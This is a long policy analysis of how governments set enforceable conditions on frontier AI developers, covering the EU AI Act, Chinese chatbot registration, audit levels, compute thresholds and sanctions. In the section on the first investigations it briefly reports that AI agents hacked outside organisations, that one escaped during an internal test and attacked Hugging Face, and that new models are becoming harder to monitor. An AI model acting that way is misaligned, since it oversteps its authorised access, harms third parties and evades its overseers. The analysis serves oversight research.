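The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. It complained that other parts were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright rules went too far, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Google signed but warned that parts of the AI Act could have unintended consequences.

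Meta refused to sign the code, arguing that the rules stifle innovation. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed either, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. All four must still follow the Act if they offer their models in Europe.

Companies that sign the EU code of practice gain legal certainty, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Since the law imposes the main duties anyway, signing adds little to C, the cost of complying. The number of signatures is therefore weak evidence that developers accept European safety rules willingly. xAI signed the safety chapter, and a year later the Future of Life Institute gave the company a failing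 grade for safety.

### The AI Office's powers

The AI Office could only encourage compliance until 2 August 2026, when it gained three powers, described by Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*:

1. It can demand documents and information.
2. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access to the model and its source code.
3. It can order a company to reduce a risk, restrict a model, or withdraw it from the market.

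During an investigation, a company can offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding. The result would be much like an American consent decree.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 101 of the Act, the same maximum applies to ignoring a request for information, although Christoph gives it as 1%. If the maximum for that were lower, a company with a serious violation to hide might do better to withhold the documents.

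The maximum fine of 3% of revenue would be $420 million for a company with revenue of $14 billion a year, the rate Anthropic reported in February 2026. If the company had a one in ten chance of being caught and paying the maximum, the expected fine would be $42 million. Delaying an important model for a month could easily cost more; the delay in the earlier example cost $117 million. The fine alone might therefore not persuade developers to wait, so their decision depends largely on whether they believe the AI Office would restrict a model.

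That threat is less believable because European governments and companies want the most capable models. When the American export order cut off Anthropic's foreign users in June 2026, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, protested that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (Xinhua, *EU official says Europe not security risk after US AI access cut*, 2026). In July she said that models with strong hacking abilities must be safe, but that Europeans must have access to them (Virkkunen, *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*). Officials who have complained about losing a model would find it hard to remove one themselves. A threat to restrict a single version or feature would be more believable.

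### The first investigations

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It asked more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia about safety, security and training (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions.

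In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). By late November it had also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). By early December the AI Office had neither announced fines nor ordered any company to restrict a model.

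The companies may have a strong legal defence. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test. Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that such tests are therefore outside the AI Office's authority. But Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale. The Code also covers a model's whole life, but a voluntary code can't extend the law. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office has little power over a dangerous model until the company decides to put it on the market.

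OpenAI told the AI Office about its attack on Hugging Face. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required this report but may not require one for future incidents. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post.

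Another gap in the Code is that the five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach starts only when the company learns that its model was involved. A developer that learns of an attack only from the victim, as OpenAI did, therefore has more time after the attack to report it than one that monitors its models well.

The AI Office also has few people to check what companies tell it. In July it had 145 staff, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). That is roughly one safety specialist for each company that received a request in August. The Commission has asked for 38 more employees in the 2027 budget, and the EU plans to expand its own capacity to test models by then. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, researchers and civil society groups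 wrote that the most demanding duties still depend on what developers report about themselves. A new whistleblower channel may help, as whistleblowers have in cases against American defence contractors.

### Delays and American pressure

The EU has postponed other parts of the Act. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, will apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026, and rules for AI inside regulated products will apply from August 2028. The start date of the rules for general-purpose models has not changed.

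The Trump administration opposed the Code from the start and accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign it. In July 2026, after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a separate competition law, Trump said that the EU was "robbing" American companies and would pay "a very big price". There is no evidence that this pressure changed the AI Office's decisions, and the Office sent its first requests for documents a few weeks later. But such requests put little burden on a company. A large fine on OpenAI, or an order to withdraw one of its models, would be much stronger evidence of how far the Commission is willing to risk a trade dispute.

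### Products that companies kept out of Europe

A developer that dislikes European rules can leave Europe or withhold a single product. Several companies have withheld products, usually temporarily.

| Product | What happened | Main rules involved | Did it return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT in Italy | OpenAI blocked Italian users in March 2023 after an order from the privacy regulator | Privacy | Yes, after four weeks, with new privacy notices and an age check |
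| Google's Bard chatbot | Google launched it in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but left out the EU | Privacy | Yes, in July 2023 |
| Meta's AI assistant | Americans got it in September 2023, and Meta paused its European launch in 2024 | Privacy | Yes, in March 2025, with fewer features |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Apple launched it in the United States in October 2024 but held it back in the EU | Competition | Yes, in April 2025 |
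| Meta's Llama models that process images | In September 2024 Meta's licence excluded developers based in the EU | Meta blamed unpredictable regulation | Not by April 2025, when the Llama 4 licence kept the exclusion |

Four of these five products reached European users within 18 months, so the companies evidently preferred complying to giving up the market permanently. Italy's order worked especially quickly because OpenAI already had ChatGPT users there to lose. Meta could hold out over Llama because it gave the models away and lost no sales by excluding European developers.

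These cases are weaker evidence about the AI Act's safety duties, because the disputes mostly concerned privacy or competition. They also show that a company rarely has to choose between offering all its products in Europe and offering none. If it can withhold one model and keep selling the rest, V − O is only the profit from that model in Europe, which limits the cost it will accept to launch there. That limit is much higher if the AI Office can credibly threaten the company's other products too.

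### Registering an AI service in China

China's rules for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to services for the public in mainland China that could influence public opinion, which in practice includes nearly every general chatbot. A company goes through four steps before launch:

1. It tests the service against a national standard, or hires another organisation to do so.
2. It sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, with its test questions and its list of blocked keywords.
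3. Provincial officials review the documents and try out the service.
4. The CAC in Beijing reviews the application and, if satisfied, adds the service to a public register.

Baidu unveiled its Ernie chatbot in March 2023 but could not open it to the public until the end of August, when the government approved a first group of services. A company that builds an app on a registered model can use a simpler procedure with its provincial office.

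The standard published in February 2024 set the pass marks listed below, and the national standard that replaced it in November 2025 kept the same basic approach.

| What testers examine | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions about all the listed risks | 1,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the service should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Harmless questions on sensitive subjects | 300 | No more than 5% refused |
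| Training data | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |

The third test stops a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse every question about politics or history.

The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", including subversion of the state, separatism and damage to the country's image, as well as terrorism and pornography. Another nine concern discrimination. The rest include trade secrets, privacy and unreliable answers in fields like medicine. A company's question bank must contain at least 50 questions on each of the first 17 risks but only 20 on each of the others, so political content gets far more attention than it would in a Western safety test.

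Dangerous capabilities get much less attention. Under the 2024 standard, companies were supposed to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but there was no test for these. The pass marks would also be far too low for such dangers. A model that gave usable instructions for a weapon in 5% of attempts would be a serious threat, because an attacker can ask repeatedly. Because the tests measure a model's answers, a very dangerous model can pass if its filters work well, even if someone could later remove them. In September 2025, Chinese authorities published a safety framework that covered loss of control and weapons of mass destruction, but it was guidance and added no test to registration.

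The CAC had registered 302 services by the end of 2024 and more than 600 by November 2025. It doesn't publish how many applications it rejects, so these figures show that many companies can pass but not how hard it is to pass.

Unregistered services risk warnings, suspension and removal from app stores. Apple removed more than 100 AI apps from its Chinese store shortly before the rules took effect. The CAC said that in the first stage of a campaign that began in April 2025, it acted against more than 3,500 AI products for violations including failure to register. Officials can also have foreign websites blocked. Violations are easy to detect because anyone can look up a chatbot in the register and ask it a forbidden question.

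The leading American developers don't offer their chatbots in mainland China, so the Chinese rules are little evidence of what those developers would accept to enter the market. Device makers have used Chinese models there instead. Samsung put Baidu's AI in the Chinese version of a phone that used Google's elsewhere, and in February 2025 Alibaba's chairman confirmed that Apple would use Alibaba's AI in its Chinese iPhones.

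### Checks before launch, and effects abroad

China makes a company wait for an official decision before releasing a model, whereas the EU lets the company decide for itself and investigates afterwards. Delay therefore costs a company in China money from the start, as it does for the owner of a new nuclear reactor, but a developer in Europe keeps earning while the AI Office reads its report. The European system is better designed to find dangerous capabilities, since it covers weapons and loss of control and gives evaluators access to a model without its usual safeguards, but the regulator can't hold the model back during its checks.

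Neither system deals well with models that a company uses only internally. China's rules exempt development that does not lead to a public service in the country, and the EU's research exemption may have a similar effect. A developer could therefore keep its most dangerous model for its own researchers and avoid most scrutiny in both markets.

European rules could still affect safety elsewhere, because a developer usually trains one model for the whole world and can reuse the tests it runs for the AI Office. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in 2025 that the safety chapter might shape what governments expect of developers globally. It is hard to tell whether this has happened, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published risk frameworks before the Code existed, and American states have since passed their own safety laws. Restrictions spread less easily than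 tests, since a company can limit a model for European users only, as Meta did with its Llama licence.

Chinese rules have had a clearer effect abroad, though not on dangerous capabilities. Chinese developers train models to avoid forbidden political answers, and some of that training remains in the open-weight versions people download in other countries. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to answer questions about subjects like the Tiananmen Square massacre, and released the altered version.

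## What made conditions hold, and how to set them for AI developers

Firms accepted most of the conditions described so far. The trouble usually came later, when they had to keep them.

| Case | What the government could withhold | What the firm had if it refused | Who checked | Sanction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Steel | Approval of its sale to Nippon Steel | No sale | Government, and anyone who can see a plant close | Government veto | Company reversed its plan for Granite City |
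| Live Nation | Merger approval | Two separate companies | Justice Department and venues; a monitor from 2020 | $1 million per violation from 2020 | Jury found a monopoly |
| T-Mobile and Dish | Merger approval | No merger; Dish could sell its spectrum | Regulators, from coverage data | Up to $2.2 billion for Dish | Coverage target met, but no lasting fourth network |
| Facebook, 2012 | A settlement | A court fight | Assessor chosen and paid by Facebook | Civil penalties | FTC alleged violations; $5 billion penalty |
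| Boeing, 2021 | A deal to avoid prosecution | A trial | Mostly Boeing | Prosecution | Government found a breach, then dropped the charge |
| Accelerated drug approval | Early sales | Wait for full proof | FDA | Withdrawal, often slow | Many trials late |
| New nuclear reactors | Permission to load fuel | An idle plant | NRC inspectors | No start | Vogtle proved compliance first |
| Medicare prices | Medicare and Medicaid sales | Private sales | CMS, pharmacies and insurers | Automatic tax; fines for overcharging | Companies agreed to prices |
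| Defence cybersecurity | Contracts | Commercial customers | Mostly the firms | Fraud lawsuits, exclusion | Uneven; outside checks suspended |
| Chips for China | Export licences | Customers elsewhere | Laboratories for speed; buyers' word for use | No further licences | Few sales, and use hard to check |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Foreign use of two models | Its older models | CAISI and other officials | Renewed controls | Commerce satisfied by September |
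| Anthropic and the Pentagon | Defence business | The rest of its market | Nobody, as no deal was reached | Exclusion | Anthropic refused |
| OpenAI and two states | An unchallenged restructuring | Its old structure, with less funding | State officials | Court order | Governance terms largely kept; safety in dispute |
| White House pledges | Nothing stated | Full access | Researchers in 2023; hired auditors in 2026 | None | 2023 pledges kept unevenly; 2026 too early to judge |
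| EU AI Act | The EU market | Sales elsewhere | AI Office, mainly from developers' reports | Fines, withdrawal | Information requests, no fines yet |
| Chinese registration | The Chinese public | Sales elsewhere | Provincial and national officials | Removal or blocking | More than 600 services registered |

Firms complied best with duties that outsiders could check, such as those involving a plant closure, a drug's price or Dish's coverage. They complied much less well with duties about motives or internal habits. To enforce these, the Justice Department had to work out why Live Nation had skipped a venue, and it relied on Boeing to report on its own compliance.

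Conditions were also more likely to hold when firms had to prove compliance before getting approval, as with new reactors and Chinese chatbots. Merging companies and makers of drugs given accelerated approval got permission first, and could then profit from evading or delaying what they owed in return.

The size of a sanction mattered less than whether the government could bear the consequences of using it. Medicare's tax applies automatically, and no drug company has chosen to pay it. The Pentagon could not easily stop buying from Boeing, or from tens of thousands of small suppliers at once.

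Several cases don't fit this pattern. Dish met a target that regulators could measure, but the target was a poor substitute for competition. The FDA knew Makena had failed its trial and still took about four years to remove it. At the Davis-Besse reactor, inspectors who worked at the plant every day missed the damage to the lid. Anthropic's promises of June 2026 were vague and the government's discretion was almost unlimited, yet Lutnick said the company had done what he asked. Anthropic already supported most of what it promised, so C, the cost of complying, was low.

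These are well-known cases, not a random sample, and failures attract more investigation than successes. They can suggest which features matter, but not how much each one matters.

### Choosing the lever

Anthropic published detailed accounts in late 2026 because it planned to sell shares, so its figures can show what a frontier developer stands to lose. Its revenue was $17 billion in the three months to September, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). That is about $5.65 billion a month. The table compares this with how much Anthropic could lose under different levers. The shares of revenue from new models and from the American market are assumptions.

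| Lever | What Anthropic would lose | Revenue at stake per month |
|---|---|---|
| One defence contract | Up to $200 million over two years | $8 million |
| All defence-related business | About $2 billion a year, the low end of its own estimate | $170 million |
| Permission to release a new model | 10% of revenue while the model waits | $565 million |
| The whole American market | Half of revenue | $2.8 billion |
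| All compute | Nearly all revenue, and its research | $5.65 billion |

At first, most of the lost revenue would also be lost profit, because Anthropic would still have to pay for its data centres. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts its purchase commitments and leases at $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Over several years Anthropic could cut its costs, and V − O would fall towards the profit it had given up. It made an operating loss in the third quarter, but its adjusted margin, which leaves out stock-based pay and some charitable charges, was 15%. At that margin, its whole business earns about $10 billion a year. Investors value the company on the expectation of far larger profits later, so a permanent ban would cost it much more than current profits suggest.

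Federal contracts give the government the least leverage. The Pentagon agreement was worth less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue in February and is worth about 0.15% now. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) reports that the company has still warned investors that losing a contract can cost more than its face value.

Compute is the strongest lever for setting conditions on AI developers. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. The company attributed its operating loss partly to $5 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its long-term deals. A company that pays such a premium has no cheap substitute. But the American government has no general power to withhold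 chips from a domestic company, and cutting off a developer's compute would also cut off all its customers.

That leaves withholding permission to release new models. Existing products would stay on sale, so a government could carry out the threat without shutting down hospitals or banks that depend on an older model. The delay would also cost a developer more than half a billion dollars a month, which is enough to matter. In the United States, making developers get permission would require a new law. Until Congress passes one, agencies could at least put the cheaper duties in their contracts.

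### What an auditor can verify

Four kinds of duty leave evidence that an outsider can examine:

- **Security controls.** An assessor can try to log in without a second factor, as in the defence programme, or try to copy a model's weights out of the system that stores them.
- **Tests before release.** An evaluator can repeat some of the developer's tests and add others that the developer hasn't seen, using a version of the model without its safeguards.
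- **Incident reports.** An auditor can compare the reports with the company's logs and interview staff. Without that access, nobody may notice a missing report.
- **Audit access.** The auditor knows whether the accounts, documents and interviews arrived on time. This is the easiest duty to check, and the other three depend on it.

Deeper audits can show more. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four "AI Assurance Levels". Its estimates of the levels' costs are loose, and many of its authors work for organisations that assess AI and could gain from compulsory audits.

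| Level | Time and access | What it can find | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks; the auditor queries several versions of a model and sees a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that take skill to bring out; differences between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months; some access to the model's internals, records and staff in several departments | Negligence; test results picked to look good | Undisclosed training runs; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
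| 3: high | Years; every model, decision and record | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception; tampered chips | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous; surprise inspections and checks built into hardware | Deliberate deception, even about small hidden runs | Entirely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026 only the first level was in use. Brundage and colleagues expected the second to be ready by the middle of the year, if companies invested in ways to protect their secrets and auditors standardised their methods. They thought the third might be possible in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, but only with large investments soon. They recommended the first level for all frontier AI and the second for the companies closest to the state of the art.

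Auditors therefore can't yet verify some important claims. An auditor can confirm that a model failed to build a cyberweapon in a particular set of tests, but not that it lacks the ability, because a more skilled tester might get it to succeed. Nor can an auditor confirm that a company has no secret model or hidden training run. Even a level 3 audit could miss unknown weaknesses in the methods developers use to make models behave as intended. A condition that a model "be safe" would be as hard to enforce as Boeing's promise to foster a culture of ethics. Requiring the company to run named tests, fix the problems they reveal and let an auditor repeat them is much less ambitious, but an outsider can tell whether the company has complied.

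An accurate audit of one model can also give a misleading picture of the company. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor may examine the best-behaved product while a riskier model runs elsewhere, or may test a version whose filters the company later changes. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on unreleased OpenAI models, which an audit of ChatGPT would not have covered. The auditor therefore needs a list of all the company's important models and must be told when they change. An audit certificate should lapse after a major change.

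Developers have begun to give outsiders deeper access. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed the section on AI that automates research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic has since said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. The evaluators would verify safety practices and report incidents. A law could make this compulsory, so that a company couldn't end the evaluators' access when they found something embarrassing.

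The developer should not choose its auditor freely, because PwC's work for Facebook shows the risk. A regulator could keep a list of accredited auditors, assign one to each company and pay it from a fee charged to all the companies. Brundage and colleagues also want a body that audits the auditors and can revoke their accreditation.

### Deciding who must comply

Laws often cover any model whose training took more than a set number of operations. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations now excludes some leading models. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer, including some that advanced the frontier (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). He added that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation.

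The main reason is that developers have learned to train equally capable models with fewer operations. In 2025 Dean Ball, a policy researcher, put the improvement at about 400% a year in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 2 × 10²⁵ in a year and 4 × 10²⁴ in two. Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵, the same as the EU's. But lowering a threshold tenfold would make up for only about 17 months of progress at Ball's rate.

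McCandlish's statement doesn't show that the threshold misses every leading model. One user replied to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) that Anthropic said "most", so its largest models may still have used more compute. In the post, backslashN worries that if small training runs can produce dangerous models, international agreements that monitor only the largest computing clusters may miss them.

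Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on another measure, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code or solve science problems. A developer could stay within such a limit and still make its model far more capable.

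It is better to cover companies than individual models, as Ball recommends. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million hours of H100 chip time at 40% of full speed. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that costs about $140 million, or 1.4% of what Anthropic spends on compute in a quarter. A company can easily keep one run below a threshold, but would find it much harder to hide $10 billion of quarterly spending. The law could cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on compute for AI development, or that in the past year produced a model within three months of the state of the art. Brundage and colleagues suggest the second test as one possible definition of the most advanced companies. The duties would apply to all of a covered company's important models, including those it never sells.

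### Sanctions, and limits on the regulator

If a regulator can only send a warning or ban a company, it will mostly send warnings. Live Nation faced this kind of gap, with penalties of $1 million at one end and a break-up at the other. A scale with more steps gives the regulator something it can use each time:

1. For a missed control or late document, the regulator sets a deadline for fixing it and publishes the result.
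2. If the company misses the deadline or reports an incident late, it pays a daily fine based on its revenue.
3. If it skips a test or refuses an auditor access, it can't release another model until it complies.
4. If a model poses a serious danger, the regulator restricts that model or the dangerous feature, and leaves the company's other products alone.
5. If the company deceives the regulator repeatedly, it loses government contracts and the right to release new models for a fixed time, and executives who signed false statements face personal penalties.

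The third step should be automatic, like Medicare's tax. The government should also make sure there are enough auditors before it sets a deadline, which it failed to do with defence cybersecurity. Only a few developers are near the frontier, but auditors with the right skills are scarce too.

A regulator with these powers could misuse them. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its position on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as quoted in Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. An official who threatened the company in the week of a large share sale could extract very large concessions. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, describes a planned sale of 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, or between $58 billion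 and $64 billion in total.

The law should therefore list the grounds for each sanction, require written reasons and evidence, and apply the same terms to every covered company. It should bar officials from asking for money, investment or political favours in return for approval. A company should get a chance to respond before it is sanctioned, except in an emergency. An emergency order could take effect at once but expire after 14 days unless a judge extended it. The June order against Anthropic lasted 18 days, and no court ruled on whether it was legal.

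### A worked example

Suppose a developer has annual revenue of $68 billion, as Anthropic would at its third-quarter rate. A new law lets it release models in the United States only if it passes a level 2 audit, meets set security controls, lets officials test models before release, and reports serious incidents within 72 hours. The assumptions below are illustrative.

The developer releases two major models a year, and government tests delay each by half a month. If the developer loses 10% of its revenue during each delay, the two delays cost $565 million. Audits cost $5 million, and extra staff, security and computing cost $130 million. The total cost of complying, C, is $700 million a year, about 80% of it from delay. A regulator could therefore cut the cost far more by running its tests alongside the developer's own than by finding cheaper auditors.

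Persuading the developer to accept is the easy part. If it refuses and loses access, it gives up $5 billion a year in profit, about half of what it would earn at Anthropic's adjusted margin. It accepts as long as it thinks the chance of losing access, q, is at least 14%, because 0.14 × $5 billion is $700 million, the annual cost of accepting.

A developer that has accepted may still break individual duties. The table applies the compliance condition to each violation.

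| Violation | Gain from cheating | Chance of getting caught (p) | Smallest loss (L) that deters it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model without the government test | $283 million | Almost 100% | $283 million |
| Hiding an incident, if only the company sees its logs | $565 million | 20% | $2.8 billion |
| Hiding an incident, with evaluators on site and rewards for whistleblowers | $565 million | 50% | $1.1 billion |
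| Running a secret internal model | $2 billion | 5% | $40 billion |

A developer that hides an incident avoids a month's delay. Suppose the penalty for hiding it is a fine of 3% of yearly revenue, the EU's maximum, and a two-month ban on new releases. The fine would cost the developer about $2 billion and the ban about $1.1 billion, or $3.2 billion in total (the figures don't sum exactly because of rounding). If the regulator always imposed both, the developer would report the incident even with a 20% chance of getting caught.

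But regulators don't always impose the maximum penalty. If the developer expects it only half the time, L drops to $1.6 billion, and p must be at least 36%. On-site evaluators would make p that high, but a system based only on the company's own reports would not.

Arbitrary sanctions weaken deterrence further. If there is also a 10% chance that the regulator will punish a developer that reported everything, getting caught raises the risk of punishment by only 40 percentage points. L is then about $1.3 billion, and with p at 50% the expected loss is about $630 million, just enough to deter the developer from hiding the incident. If the chance of unfair punishment is 20%, the expected loss falls to about $475 million, and the developer is better off hiding it. In this example, the right to a fair hearing encourages compliance as much as a large fine does.

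No government is likely to impose the $40 billion penalty in the last row of the table, which is about four years of the developer's profit at that margin. To deter secret internal models, a government would first have to raise p, probably by making companies account for how they use their compute.

### How existing proposals compare

Ball would let private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, certify developers that choose to join. Certified developers would be protected from tort liability, meaning lawsuits for damages, when customers misuse their models. The value of access, V − O, is then the liability the company expects to avoid. If that is $200 million a year, the company won't accept oversight that costs $700 million. The sanction is easy to apply because revoking a certificate removes the protection without taking a product away from any customer. But some victims would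 lose their claim for damages. The protection is also worth little to a company that doesn't expect to lose such lawsuits, and it adds little deterrence against disasters too large for the company to pay for anyway.

The law professor Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, propose making private oversight compulsory. The government would license private regulators and set the results they must achieve, and each developer would have to buy oversight from one of them. Competition among regulators might produce better methods than a single agency would. But developers might pick the most lenient regulator, and the government may not discover this until something goes wrong, because catastrophes are too rare to be a regular measure of performance.

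Other proposals, sometimes called "catalytic regulation", reward companies that go beyond the minimum. Insurers could charge audited developers less, or government agencies could prefer them as suppliers. Brundage and colleagues recommend building audits into government purchasing and clarifying whether insurance covers harm from AI. An official can withhold a reward much more easily than a licence, so the threat is credible, but the rewards are probably too small to make a developer delay an important model.

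According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Anthropic describes the draft bill that leaked in October as a version of the policy framework it has promoted since June. Under the bill, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine developers periodically. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have to report it within 72 hours. Amodei's June 2026 proposal was stronger in one respect, because it would have let the government block dangerous models on the basis of outside assessments.

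The draft makes it hard for the government to act on such a report. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries (TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not defer to the department or the evaluators and would have to weigh the harm to the developer.

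Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compares Anthropic's draft bill unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July. Both bills require outside evaluators and override state laws on frontier AI. But under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer quoted by Hashim, expects evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audits. Hashim considers Anthropic's draft better on company security, models that escape containment and AI that automates research. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

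Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved after the June order, but its draft goes too far. If a model might help someone build a biological weapon, waiting for a trial could be much worse than losing two weeks of sales. A short emergency order followed by quick court review would protect the company without leaving the regulator powerless. Combining that with licensed evaluators and Ball's focus on companies would fix the main weakness of each proposal.

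### Large firms, relocation and antitrust

Compulsory audits could protect large developers from competition. A $1 million audit is trivial for Anthropic but would take a fifth of a start-up's $5 million budget. The cost of defence cybersecurity rules shows that this concern is real. The simplest answer is to exempt small companies until they approach the frontier, when they will usually have raised far more money. The threshold for coverage must move with the frontier, since Ball warns that a fixed one gradually catches smaller firms. Large developers could still use their influence to write standards that suit their own methods, so they should not control the body that sets the standards.

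Some developers might threaten to move abroad, but moving would not help them much if the condition applied to every company that sells in the United States, wherever it is based. Moving would also be slow and expensive for a company with $895 billion of commitments. A country that offered weak rules and plenty of chips could still attract new developers, especially those that don't need American customers. Export licences could limit that, but only while the chips remain hard to replace.

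Under antitrust law, rivals that agree to delay their models or hold back a feature may be restricting competition illegally, even if they do it for safety. Ball notes that sharing safety information directly could raise similar problems, and suggests passing it through the government or another third party. A legal duty on each company separately requires no agreement between rivals. Voluntary efforts such as the White House accord give companies less protection, because encouragement from officials doesn't by itself exempt them from antitrust law.

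### Open-weight models and internal use

The best open-weight models are only months behind the leading closed ones, and Ball notes that people can often remove the open models' safeguards with very little computing power. A condition on frontier developers therefore can't keep a dangerous ability from the public for long.

But a few months can be useful. Anthropic first gave Mythos 5 to organisations that defend computer systems, so they could look for flaws before attackers had an equally good tool. Testing the leading models also shows governments which abilities will soon be widely available. If tests show that the next generation of open-weight models will help people make biological weapons, governments have some time to tighten controls on the materials. A large developer should have to pass its tests before it releases open weights, because it can't take the model back. This condition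 would have little effect on a foreign developer that gives its models away and sells nothing in the country.

Internal use is a more serious gap. A developer can use its best model for its own research without offering it to anyone else, and this may be the most dangerous use. Rijo reports that Anthropic wrote in its amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. A rule that applied only when a model went on sale would give developers a reason to keep their most powerful models private.

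The condition can cover internal models if it applies to the whole company. To sell any new model, a developer would have to let auditors examine the models it uses in-house, how it oversees them and how it divides its compute between research and customers. Anthropic already publishes some measurements of this kind, including how much of its AI research is done by AI. But until level 3 audits are possible, a determined company could probably hide a model from its auditors.

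A developer might also decide that it no longer needs the market. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Its operating expenses were $17.5 billion in the third quarter, so at that rate it could run for about two years with no revenue, though lenders and investors might withdraw their support much sooner. But a company might think it worth giving up its sales if it believed it was two years from building AI far more capable than people. The threat of losing customers would then have little effect, and the government would need power over the company's compute.
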